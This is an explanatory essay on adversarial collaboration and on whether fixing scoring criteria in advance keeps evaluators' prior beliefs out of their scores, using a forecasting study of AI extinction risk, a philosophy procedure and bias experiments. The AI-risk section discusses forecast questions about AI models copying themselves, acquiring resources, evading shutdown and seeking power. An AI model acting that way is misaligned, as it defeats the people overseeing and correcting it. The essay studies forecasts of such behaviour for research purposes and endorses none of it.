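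$$\text{VOI} = \sum_{c} P(c)\left[P(U \mid c)\log_{10}\frac{P(U \mid c)}{P(U)} + P(\neg U \mid c)\log_{10}\frac{P(\neg U \mid c)}{P(\neg U)}\right]$$

For Alice, the bracket comes to about 0.0080 if the answer is yes and 0.0027 if it is no. Weighting these by 35% and 65% gives 0.0045. The researchers compared this with the value of an oracle who could tell her whether the catastrophe will happen. For someone who thinks the catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening, the oracle is worth 0.217, so the crux is worth about 2% of perfect knowledge. The researchers used logarithms because they thought that going from 0.1% to 0.2% is often a bigger change than going from 15% to 18%.

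Value of discrimination, the second measure, is how much two people expect the answer to reduce their disagreement. Suppose two people give a catastrophe probabilities $a$ and $b$. Their disagreement is what each would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right, using a score based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Added together, the two gains are

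$$D(a,b) = (a-b)\,\log_{10}\frac{a/(1-a)}{b/(1-b)}$$

The value of discrimination is the present $D$ minus the average $D$ across the possible answers, weighted by the chance of each answer. If the value is positive, the two opponents expect to be closer together once the answer is known, and if it is negative, further apart.

### Why the best crux would close so little of the gap

The best question on this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective strategies for copying themselves, acquire resources, and evade being switched off "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. The question was the best available crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one concerned participant.

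| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance that the answer is yes | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Chance of catastrophe if no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

To weight the two outcomes, the researchers took the geometric mean of Blake's and Yael's odds, which gives a 22% probability of yes. On the logarithmic scale, the expected disagreement falls by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues reported this as a drop from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or about 1.2 points. A direct average of the two gaps in the table gives about 21.7, a drop of 1.0 points. The researchers seem to have taken 5.35% off the gap in points, although that percentage applies to the logarithmic scale. The difference hardly affects their conclusion. The forecasts and code are in the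 Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* repository.

The table also shows why the number is so small. A yes would widen their disagreement, because Yael would become much more worried while Blake's view would barely change. A no would narrow it, but only because Yael would become slightly less worried. Neither answer would make them meet in the middle, as people often expect a good crux to do.

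Probability also limits how much Yael and Blake can expect to narrow their gap. Yael can't expect to become less worried, because then Yael's forecast should already be lower. If the chance of yes is Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, and if it is Blake's 15%, the expected gap is about 20.9. So the expected narrowing in points comes almost entirely from their disagreement about how likely a yes is. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, two people who disagree a lot probably won't find any single question that they expect to close much of the gap, because if there were one, they would already disagree less.

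The skeptics had even less room to change their estimates. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. An answer in 2030 also leaves seventy years in which either outcome could still happen.

The crux is still useful. If the answer turns out to be no, Blake and Yael will be 3.5 points closer, more than three times the expected figure. The median skeptic would go from 0.1% to 1% after a yes, but thought the chance of a yes was only 1%. The Institute called unlikely but alarming events like this "red flags". For two people trying to agree on what to watch for, a list of red flags may be more useful than a list of questions with high expected value, because it commits each of them to a reaction before the event.

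### Why the two groups' best cruxes differed

The table below shows six of the questions. Each pair of numbers gives the concerned group's median, then the skeptics'. The last column is the expected fall in disagreement for the median pair, so a negative number means the answer is expected to increase their disagreement.

| Question, to resolve by 2030 | Chance of yes | Chance of catastrophe if yes | Value of information, as a share of the oracle's | Expected fall in disagreement |
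|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous capabilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 1.35% / 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 2.43% / 0% | −10.33% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 0.43% / 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Major powers declare war on each other | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 2.04% / 0% | 2.11% |
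| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% / 20% | 25% / 0.75% | 0% / 0.45% | 0% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 0.10% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |

Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If three of the five alignment researchers (who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic wouldn't move. One skeptic, Gus, said these researchers think very differently from him, and he wasn't sure why he should follow them later if they couldn't convince him now.

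Riley, a concerned participant at 30%, would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, a skeptic at 0.0000001%, would not change her estimate either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so the question would most likely widen the gap between Riley and Claire by making Riley more worried.

These results fit Kahneman's remark that we believe what the people we trust believe. But the researchers favoured a kinder explanation: if people whose reasoning you respect have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something important. Either way, a pair of evaluators has the same problem. If the trade officials' crux is what the leading experts on export controls will conclude, the supporter and the opponent will name different experts.

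The other cruxes differed because the groups were uncertain about different things. Many skeptics thought killing every human would be extremely hard, so news about lethal technology would matter to them. They would also pay attention if developers had to shut down an AI system for seeking power, because they doubted that systems would do so by default. The concerned group thought extinction was a real possibility unless researchers solved the alignment problem, so they wanted to know whether a solution was coming. A widely accepted solution in principle would have lowered the median concerned participant's risk estimate from 25% to 2%, but left the median skeptic's unchanged.

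Opponents may also agree that a question matters but disagree about what its answer would mean. The clearest case was the longer-term question of whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower it, and four thought it would make no difference. Both groups were split. Some participants reasoned that an economy growing that fast must contain very powerful AI, and others that people must have learned to control it. A few of the concerned participants would even find a positive result from METR slightly reassuring, because it would show that evaluators had caught the danger in time.

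A conditional forecast is also different from a claim about cause and effect. Someone who says they would be more worried if the US government passed strict AI rules by 2030 may still think the rules would help, because they may expect governments to pass such rules only after something has gone badly wrong. The trade officials could misread each other's concessions in the same way. If the opponent says he would rate controls higher after another country adopted them, he may mean the extra controls would make the policy work better, or that the other country probably knows something he doesn't.

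Several popular questions had no value for the median person in either group, including questions about strong US growth and a legal requirement to test AI systems before release. In some cases the wording was the problem. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems would develop power-seeking sub-goals, but a question about peer-reviewed demonstrations of this scored zero. Some participants thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and Wesley, in the concerned group, complained that his answer depended entirely on who would judge them.

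### Four explanations of the disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations of why the two groups disagreed. If the cause was a lack of engagement, as Alexander had suspected, 80 hours of engagement should have reduced the disagreement. The participants seemed to understand each other. When the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, the concerned group's summary of the skeptical case closely matched the skeptics' own. Both versions included the difficulty of killing everyone and the lack of real-world evidence.

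The skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case was a weaker match. The concerned group's first argument was that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, and a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the skeptics' summary left this out. The omission matters because the skeptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction would require many things to go wrong. If you start from survival, every extra step towards extinction makes it less likely, but if you start from a world with a much more capable AI, every extra safeguard that has to hold makes survival less likely. Someone could miss this and still list the rest of the opposing arguments. Some participants also complained that the other side misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues called their evidence against misunderstanding as an explanation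 for the disagreement "moderate", which seems right.

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. No single question accounted for more than about 5–10% of the disagreement, but all of them together might account for more. The answers are presumably related, since in a world where AI systems evade shutdown, they are also more likely to write and deploy new AI systems. Seeing five such events might reduce the disagreement by far more than five times as much as seeing one, or by hardly more than one would. The researchers never asked for forecasts that depended on several answers at once, so we can't tell from the study which is right.

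The strongest evidence was for the third explanation, that the groups had different expectations about the longer term. Both groups thought AI would probably surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the median probabilities were 90% for skeptics and 88% for the concerned), but they disagreed about what would follow. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Skeptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and perhaps a decision not to deploy such systems widely.

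The groups came closer together when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

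The two groups gave these outcomes similar chances over a thousand years, 40% and 30%, and mainly disagreed about when. But part of this agreement comes from adding up different fears. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher median chance, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in a way that badly reduced human well-being. Opponents can usually agree more by making a category broader, but the broader the category, the less informative the agreement. A forecast for 3023 is also even harder to check than one for 2100.

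The fourth explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. The skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. A forum reader objected that the concerned group's position counts as a worldview only if they also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on such arguments, because the other side can point to the past. A third accepted this but thought it no excuse, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever makes them.

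One could test the worldview explanation by asking the same people about other disputes in which a long theoretical argument conflicts with precedent. The Institute listed this as future work. Until someone does it, the explanation is plausible but mostly describes how the two groups argued about AI.

Many skeptics did not consider their own forecasts reassuring. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity and a 25% chance should lead to the same policy, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". The study's most useful finding for evaluators of policy advice may be that two people can disagree by a factor of 25 about a risk and still agree about what to do, as long as both estimates are above the point at which they would act. The trade officials could start by asking whether their disagreement about the rival's timetable would change their recommendation,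 and set it aside if it wouldn't.

### How the forecasts have fared since

The collaboration's forecasts date from spring 2023, so they shouldn't be taken as current opinion. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Its subtitle, "Exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration", is more pessimistic than the original's "potential and pitfalls".

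Most of the cruxes won't resolve until 2030, but some forecasts from the earlier tournament have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and domain experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. Across that question and three standard tests of language models, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

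This counts somewhat against the skeptics, most of whom were superforecasters, and especially against their starting assumption that the world changes slowly. But the same forecasters were too optimistic about green hydrogen and machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Over all 38 questions, the two kinds of forecaster were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than a simple rule of predicting no change.

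The correlations between accuracy on the short-term questions and views of long-term risk were also all close to zero. If the more accurate forecasters had been more worried, an outsider would have had a reason to trust the worried group about 2100. The data may be too limited to reveal such a link, because there were only 38 questions, many of them about slow-moving things like the cost of hydrogen.

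The skeptics' answers from 2023 also limit how much AI's progress should change their forecasts. The median skeptic said that learning whether AI could solve novel mathematical problems, or reach the level of coding the organisers had specified, would not affect their forecast of catastrophe. They had already expected powerful AI by 2100 and doubted catastrophe for other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone. A skeptic who stays at 0.1% is therefore being consistent, while one who becomes much more worried because of AI's progress in mathematics would have to explain what they missed in 2023.

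The crux about dangerous capabilities is harder to judge than it looks. A yes requires METR or a similar organisation to conclude that leading models have all three abilities, so finding only one isn't enough, nor is an incident in which an AI system temporarily escapes its operators' control. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on LessWrong found the criteria confusing. He thought that, on one reading, a model that needs specialised hardware would have to do work that would take a team of human engineers, which is much harder than the rest of the list. James, a skeptic, said during the project that a model might pass "but only barely", and that people would probably respond to a yes by strengthening their safeguards.

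James wrote this down before anyone knew the answer, but it still means the two groups could agree in 2030 that the answer is yes and disagree about whether that is what they meant by yes. The participants' forecasts also shifted with small changes in how the organisers asked. The median concerned participant gave yes a 40% chance in the ten-minute version and 25% in the one-hour version, which had very slightly different wording.

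### Disputes that no observation would decide

The people arguing about AI could at least name events that would bear on their dispute. In philosophy and some parts of physics, two theories may predict all the same observations. In *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen and the physicist Markus Müller proposed a procedure for disputes that experiments can't readily resolve. They couldn't find any philosophy journal article that applied a rigorous adversarial procedure to a purely theoretical dispute, although there are many books in which opponents exchange essays and replies.

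Their procedure has an advocate, who defends a theory, and a critic, who objects to it. The theory can also be an argument, a proof or a policy proposal. A neutral mediator is optional. The five steps are:

1. The two identify the theory's weak points and agree on what kind of evidence or argument would answer the critic's concerns, or show that the theory needs revising.
2. The critic writes the strongest version of the theory in his own words, and practises defending it, while the advocate checks that he has it right.
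3. The critic develops objections. The advocate checks that each one is aimed at the version they agreed on in the second step.
4. The advocate answers using only ideas already in the published theory. They repeat the third and fourth steps as often as they need to.
5. At least one of them concedes something. Either the critic concedes that the theory can meet an objection without revision, though only through a new and non-obvious argument, or the advocate concedes that the theory needs new ideas or changes.

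Making the critic defend the theory goes further than the summaries in the AI risk project, where people could list the opposing arguments after a few calls. A critic who has to answer questions about a theory in front of an audience finds out which parts he only thought he understood. McQueen and Müller add that defending the theory may also lead the critic to better objections.

Opponents find it harder to agree in advance on what would change their minds when they are relying on arguments rather than an experiment. Kahneman could say beforehand that a certain average would count against him, because he could describe the result without knowing whether it would occur. You can't describe in advance the argument that will persuade you, because if you could state it fully, you would already have it. But the two sides can agree on a kind of failure. For example, they might agree that it counts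 against the theory if it can answer a particular question only by adding an assumption.

### The case of realism

McQueen and Müller worked out the template over several years in two projects, swapping roles after the first. In the first, McQueen defended a proposal he had developed with Chalmers that links consciousness to the way quantum systems settle into one definite state. Müller questioned whether anyone could still test it in practice. They built the smallest test case they could, with the physicist Ian Durham as mediator. They found that the equations need surprisingly many extra terms if the speed of this settling is to depend on differences in the quality of experience.

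The second project, McQueen and Müller's *Realism about the external world* (2026), takes up one of the oldest disputes in philosophy. McQueen, a realist, thinks we all live in an external physical world governed by laws. Müller defends a theory he calls Algorithmic Idealism, in which only "self states" exist fundamentally. Each is a pattern of information that fully describes what someone is at one moment, including their experiences and memories. These patterns aren't located anywhere, and the physical world emerges from them as a very good approximation.

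Without a world to carry a person from one moment to the next, the theory needs another rule for what happens. In the simplest version, a self state is a string of 0s and 1s, and the next state adds one more digit. The chance of adding digit $b$ to string $x$ is

$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{P(xb)}{P(x)}$$

where $P$ gives a higher probability to strings that a short computer program can produce. After a long string of alternating 0s and 1s that ends in 1, the next digit is much more likely to be 0, because "keep alternating" is a shorter program than "alternate, then stop". Your own state is an enormous string full of regularities, and the simplest account of them is a world with stable physical laws. The theory therefore predicts that you will go on experiencing what looks like such a world. (Müller and McQueen call this version preliminary, partly because it assumes that nobody ever forgets anything.)

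This is why no ordinary observation would decide between the two. On both views, we should expect the sun to rise tomorrow. Müller's case for idealism rests on puzzles about observers, such as the Boltzmann brain problem. If the universe is large enough, random fluctuations will somewhere produce copies of you, with your memories. To work out what you should expect to happen to you next, a realist seems to need to know which copy you are. On Algorithmic Idealism, you are just the pattern, so there is no further fact about which copy you are, and the rule above determines what you should expect.

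McQueen wrote one objection to the theory's framework and another to its answer to the Boltzmann brain problem, and Müller replied to both. They judged that the collaboration met their condition for success, because answering the objections led to new developments in the theory. They left readers to decide whether those developments were good enough.

### What counted as progress

McQueen and Müller count a collaboration as successful if it produces insights that go well beyond the existing literature, even if nobody gives up a theory or stops being skeptical of one. This resembles the standard that Kahneman and Hertwig set for themselves, but it has an extra safeguard because each of the two outcomes requires a concession from the person it hurts. Either the critic admits that the theory survived, or the advocate admits that it was incomplete. Opponents have little reason to make such admissions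 lightly, but both also want a paper, and on this template they get one only if somebody concedes something.

That rule also keeps some results from being published. If the advocate easily answers every objection from published work, the template counts the collaboration as not yet successful. Readers will never hear about the objections that turned out to be weak, only about theories that had to be revised. Kahneman's rules avoid this by having both sides commit to an article before they know the result.

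Being forced to revise a theory also isn't always progress. The template has no counterpart to Lakatos's test of whether a repair leads to successful predictions, and it could hardly have one in a dispute that observation can't decide. A theory might gain an extra assumption in each of several successful collaborations and end up more complicated but no more likely to be true. The procedure also tests only one theory at a time. McQueen listed objections to idealism, but realism faced no matching list.

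The template probably suits policy advice better than metaphysics, because people expect to fill gaps in a policy memo. Suppose the opponent of export controls, acting as critic, writes the strongest case for the AI system's recommendation, and the supporter corrects any part that is too weak. The critic then objects that controls would prompt state investment in the rival's own machines. The supporter may answer only with what is in the memo. If the memo addresses this investment, the critic has to say whether the answer is adequate. If it doesn't, the supporter has to concede that the recommendation needs another argument or condition, such as a ministry review of the controls once the rival's spending passes a certain level.

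The two officials could agree on that concession without waiting five years, even if they still disagree about export controls. They would need a much faster version of the procedure, since McQueen and Müller took several years and the ministry has a month. If their real disagreement is the moral one that worried Tetlock, the procedure can reveal it but has no step for settling it.

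## Does fixing the criteria in advance keep priors out of the scores?

The two trade officials may never agree on how bad it would be to let the rival have the machines, but they could still agree, before reading the memo, on how to score it. Whether this keeps their opinions on export controls out of the scores depends on how those opinions would get in.

### Four points of entry

Suppose each official scores the memo on several criteria, weights and adds the scores, and gives a final mark. The official's prior can influence the mark at four points.

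| Where the prior enters | What the opponent of controls might do | What an agreement made beforehand can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of criteria | Notice that the memo leaves out smuggling and decide that a good memo must cover it | Rule out criteria invented to fit this memo |
| Weights | Decide that the memo's weakest part matters most | Rule out weights changed after reading |
| Reading of a criterion | Give 1 out of 4 for "states its assumptions" where the supporter gives 3 | Narrow the choice with anchors, though he still has to judge the text |
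| Overall judgement | Reach a total of 7 and enter a 4, because the advice still seems wrong | Forbid it, though he can go back and lower the parts |

A little algebra shows how much of the gap between the officials an agreement can remove. Let $w_i$ be the weight an official gives to criterion $i$, $s_i$ his score on it, and $o$ whatever he adds or subtracts at the end. For officials $A$ and $B$, with bars for the average of the two, the gap between their final marks is exactly

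$$S_A - S_B = \sum_i \bar w_i\,(s_{A,i}-s_{B,i}) \;+\; \sum_i (w_{A,i}-w_{B,i})\,\bar s_i \;+\; (o_A-o_B)$$

The three terms come from how the officials read the criteria, how they weight them, and how they adjust the total. If only one official uses a criterion, the other gives it a weight of zero, so disagreement about which criteria to use is part of the weighting term. An agreed rubric makes the weighting term zero, and a rule against adjusting the total removes the adjustment term, so only the reading term remains.

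A small gap between the officials' scores doesn't mean the scores are neutral. If the agreed rubric covered only national security, the officials might give nearly identical scores, and both would overrate memos in favour of controls. Writing the rubric early doesn't prevent this, because both officials already know the usual arguments and can guess which criteria will favour which conclusion. The safeguard is that each official can reject a slanted set of criteria.

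### Committing to criteria before seeing the candidates

In 2005 Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published three experiments on how people choose criteria when hiring. In one, people judged applicants for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little education, and others were well educated but had little experience on the street. The researchers varied which of them was a man. Participants rated whatever strengths the man had as more important for a police chief, though they did not think the men had better qualities than women with the same record. In another experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to their criteria before learning the applicants' sex.

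Fifteen years later, Uhlmann helped to test his own findings. In *Creative destruction in science*, Tierney, Hardy and colleagues combined materials from the first of the 2005 experiments with some from a 2007 follow-up, and used a much larger sample than the small originals. Male evaluators favoured women slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had almost no preference. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 expected the men to discriminate against women.

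The applicant's sex also had no overall effect on which qualities people thought the job required. But participants who saw themselves as especially objective tended to choose criteria that favoured the women, the reverse of the original pattern. Men who had taken part in similar studies before were more likely to prefer women, so some of the men may have been trying not to look sexist. Whatever the explanation, an evaluator's confidence in his own objectivity doesn't justify skipping the rubric.

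The replication did not include the experiment on committing to criteria in advance. Repeating it would have revealed little, because these participants did not show the discrimination against women that commitment removed in the original study. The famous result that setting criteria early prevents hiring bias therefore still depends on one small experiment.

Better evidence comes from a different subject. In *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*, Ebersole (2019) tested how pre-commitment affects people's evaluations of scientific studies. As Tierney and colleagues describe the experiment, participants read about studies of whether home care or day care is better for children. One method assigned children to each kind of care at random, and the other compared statistically matched children. Some participants had to say which method was more valid before they learned what each study had found.

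Like the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment, participants who hadn't committed in advance rejected the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. Among those who had committed, initial beliefs did not predict the ratings, and participants changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. The replication paper, which Ebersole coauthored, reanalysed his data and got the same result, so the two count as one experiment.

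The reanalysis also looked at parents who thought home care was better but used day care, or expected to. They presumably hoped their belief was wrong, but their ratings followed it. Since hopes had no visible influence on anyone's ratings, the experiment can't show whether committing to criteria in advance would remove such an influence. That question matters for someone like a trade official who has staked his career on export controls, because he probably has hopes as well as beliefs about them.

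Both experiments also made the criteria easy to apply. People need little judgement to see that a study assigned children at random or that an applicant has a degree, once the description includes it. All that was left to decide was how much these things should count, which is what committing in advance fixes. But two people can accept the criterion "realistic about the rival's timetable" and its weight and still disagree about whether a memo meets it.

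### What a commitment covers

In their working paper *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) tested what happens when the commitment covers one judgement but not a closely related one. They ran a preregistered survey of 2,000 Americans on nine issues, including climate change, police racism and taxes on the rich, and asked each person about five issues picked at random.

For each issue, participants first guessed a fact, such as how many of the past 20 years were the hottest on record according to NASA. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups:

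- The control group gave their opinion on a related question, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").
- The information group learned the true figure, which for climate was 19, and then gave their opinion.
- The hypothetical group said what their opinion would be if the figure were a certain number. They did this for three numbers, one of which was the true one, but nobody told them which.

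People in the hypothetical group said the true figure would shift their opinions noticeably, but people who actually learned it gave opinions statistically indistinguishable from those of the control group. The difference between the hypothetical and informed groups came mainly from unwelcome facts, those that better fitted the other party's picture of the world. For example, 26.4% of the people police shot and killed between 2015 and 2020 were black, which is lower than most people guessed and much lower than most Democrats guessed.

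At the end of the survey, the hypothetical group learned the true figures and gave their actual opinions on two questions per issue, though they had committed themselves on only one. For example, someone might have said how the NASA figure would affect their belief that climate change is happening, but not their support for costly action against it. People did more or less what they had said they would on the question they had answered hypothetically, but on the other they resisted the fact almost as much as people who had made no commitment.

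A week later, Lilley and Wheaton asked everyone for their opinions again. Much of the resistance had returned, even on the questions covered by a commitment. It was still weaker on those questions than on the others, but the difference was statistically significant under only one of their two scoring methods.

People in the study had to give an opinion for three different figures in a row, so they may have felt that the answer ought to change each time and claimed more flexibility than they had. They may also have kept their commitments mainly to be consistent with an answer they had given minutes earlier. That would be good enough for scoring advice, since a recorded concession is meant to get the official to do what he said he would do. A wish to be consistent would also explain why the effect didn't spread to the neighbouring question.

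Suppose the opponent of export controls has promised to raise his score for "feasible" if the memo shows that the other supplier countries are willing to join. The memo shows this, and he raises the score. But he promised nothing about "weighs the costs to our own industry", so he criticises the memo more harshly there than he would have before, and his total barely moves. A single concession could therefore shift his prior's influence from one criterion to another without reducing it. The officials would do better to record a concession for each criterion and for the total, and to have that record in front of them when they score. Nobody seems to have tested whether a reminder restores the effect after a week.

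Lilley and Wheaton's participants barely responded to the facts, whereas most people in the rigidity study by Bowes and colleagues moved towards evidence about the claim they were rating. Lilley and Wheaton's participants had to get from a statistic to an opinion about policy or society, which leaves more room to decide that the statistic doesn't matter. Scoring a policy memo involves both kinds of judgement, and priors probably influence scores for "the figures are correct" less than scores for "the figures support the recommendation".

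### How much freedom a fixed question leaves

Analysts can reach very different results even when the question and the data are fixed. In a 2018 study led by Raphael Silberzahn, 29 teams used the same data on football players and referees to test whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect in that direction, and nine did not. The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89, which means slightly lower odds of a red card for dark-skinned players, to 2.93, which means nearly three times the odds. The median was 1.31.

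The teams differed because the question left many decisions open, such as which other facts about a player to adjust for. The 29 teams used 21 different combinations of these facts. Most of the teams' decisions were defensible, and a team could make any of them and still be answering the question.

In the red card study, the analysts' prior beliefs about the answer did not explain the differences between their results. In the immigration study that Borjas reanalysed, the analysts' opinions did matter. This may be because few people have a political identity tied to red cards, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure. If the trade officials' scores still differ after they agree on a rubric, that doesn't prove their priors caused the gap, because two officials with the same view of export controls might also read "states its assumptions" differently.

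Writing down the analysis in advance removes some of these choices if people stick to the plan. Aline Claesen and colleagues compared 27 preregistered studies in *Psychological Science* with their plans and found only two without any departures. Researchers disclosed every departure in one study and none in nine. Departures can be sensible, as when the Cogitate team switched to a less noisy measure of synchrony and said so. But readers who see "preregistered" and don't check the plan won't know which choices were made after the data came in.

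A vague plan leaves even more room for priors, and no one has to depart from it. Someone who predicts that a treatment will "improve health" can later point to whichever of five measures improved. Similarly, with a rubric item such as "is realistic", the supporter can cite the memo's caution about the newest machines and the opponent its optimism about allies, while both follow the rubric.

An official can obey the rule against adjusting the total and still defeat its purpose. If his scores add up to 7 and he thinks the memo deserves a 4, he can go back and take a point or so off each of three criteria. The arbiter can make this harder by collecting the criterion scores one at a time and revealing the total only once they are final. That stops the official from working backwards from the sum, but not from a general impression he formed on the first page.

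There is also a case for letting him express that impression. A memo could do well on every criterion and still rely on a treaty that doesn't exist, because no criterion checks whether the treaties are real. The officials could give a separate overall score with written reasons and leave the rubric total unchanged. The ministry would then see when the two scores differ, and whether the reason is a missing criterion or just dislike of the conclusion.

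### When the threshold is a value judgement

Some criteria need a cutoff, and the facts don't determine where it should be. In the adversarial collaboration *Students’ motives for restricting academic freedom*, for example, the two sides could agree on nearly everything except what would count as bad. The proponents registered 20% support for restrictions as problematic.

Two of the researchers, Matthias Revers and Richard Traunmüller, had published a controversial study of free speech at a German university in 2020. They expected students to want restrictions mainly out of dislike for conservative views. Two critics, Claudia Diehl and Nils Weidmann, expected students to care about academic standards and harm to vulnerable groups, not about whether a view was conservative. Alexander Wuttke was the impartial referee. The five agreed on a design in which students read about invented campus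 talks and said whether the university should cancel the talk, withdraw a teaching offer, remove the speaker's book from the library or allow protests.

The first experiment involved 1,003 students in Germany. The researchers varied the viewpoint, the speaker (a professor presenting research or a journalist giving an opinion), whether the talk included a policy recommendation, and whether campus groups had complained about it. The table shows how many students supported each action when a professor presented research, made no recommendation, and no campus groups had complained.

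| Action | Research with a progressive conclusion | Research with a conservative conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the talk | 6% | 23% |
| Withdraw the teaching offer | 4% | 19% |
| Remove the book | 3% | 11% |
| Allow protests | 45% | 65% |

Support for restricting conservative research reached the 20% benchmark for a problem on two of the four measures, and support for withdrawing the teaching offer was one point below it. Support for allowing protests passed 20% even for progressive research, so the benchmark apparently didn't suit that measure, which many students may not regard as a restriction. The scenario also mattered. When a journalist gave a conservative opinion with a policy recommendation, and campus groups had complained, 51% wanted to cancel the talk. Registering the benchmark in advance did not settle which of the four actions and which kind of talk it applied to, or how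 to interpret 19%.

The article always attributes the benchmark to the proponents. It reports no endorsement or rival figure from the critics, so the 20% was one side's commitment rather than an agreed criterion. The critics did accept the design, the four hypotheses and a joint conclusion that viewpoint discrimination is a key reason for students' demands. Accepting that conclusion was a concession, because they had predicted no difference between conservative and progressive talks.

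The proponents had also wrongly predicted that students would treat opinions and research alike, and that a policy recommendation would make no difference. Opinions and policy recommendations each raised support for cancelling a talk by 7 points, while a conservative viewpoint raised it by 31. Each side was mostly right about two of the four registered hypotheses. If all four count equally, the result is a draw, but if the size of the effects matters, the proponents won easily. Like Cogitate, the article gives no rule for combining the hypotheses.

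Values have a legitimate place in setting a threshold. *How can we make sound replication decisions?* (Davis-Stober, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vaccine trial, where concern about serious side effects is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before declaring that the vaccine works. That concern should influence the sample size and the statistical threshold, but the evaluation of the results should follow the evidence. The trade officials could address Tetlock's worry about standards of proof in a similar way. Each would state beforehand how much evidence he needs to support a control, and the arbiter could report the verdict under both standards. This wouldn't settle the moral dispute, but it would keep it from showing up as a disagreement about whether the memo cites its sources.

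### Applying a fair criterion unevenly

The students also show how people can apply a shared criterion unevenly. Nearly everyone thinks a university should hold research to a higher standard than a journalist's opinion. In an exploratory analysis, students applied that standard only to conservative talks. They penalised a conservative speaker, but not a progressive one, for giving an opinion instead of presenting research. The same was true of policy recommendations. A student could sincerely report caring about academic standards and give a reasonable-looking score on that criterion, even though the speaker's viewpoint had decided whether the criterion mattered.

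The critics replied that conservative talks might get lower marks because students thought they did more harm. To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment with 1,117 students and told some of them what harm each talk, conservative or progressive, might do. If students had been overlooking the harm of progressive views, this should have narrowed the difference between the two, but it didn't. In a third experiment, the researchers asked 1,233 students how harmful the talk was. Students rated conservative talks as more harmful by about a point, and this accounted for between 49% and 66% of the effect of viewpoint on the four actions. The researchers concluded that the evidence supported both sides.

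I think the third experiment is less of a draw than it looks. The students rated the talk's harm after reading it, and the researchers note that such ratings are not free from ideological bias. A student might oppose a talk because it seems harmful, or find it harmful because he opposes it. Random assignment can't separate these explanations, since the researchers randomized the viewpoint but not the students' perception of harm. The same problem arises when the opponent of export controls gives a memo a low score for "considers the risks". He may have found a real omission, or his opinion of controls may have made the risks look larger.

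The researchers tested which talks were politically balanced by comparing how often conservative students believed the progressive version with how often progressive students believed the conservative one. They then repeated the main analysis on the two topics where the rates were similar. A rubric could be tested in a similar way, using pairs of memos of similar quality with opposite recommendations. If the opponent finds more missing risks in every memo that favours controls than in its pair, the cause is probably his reading rather than the memos.

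### What rubrics for AI answers show

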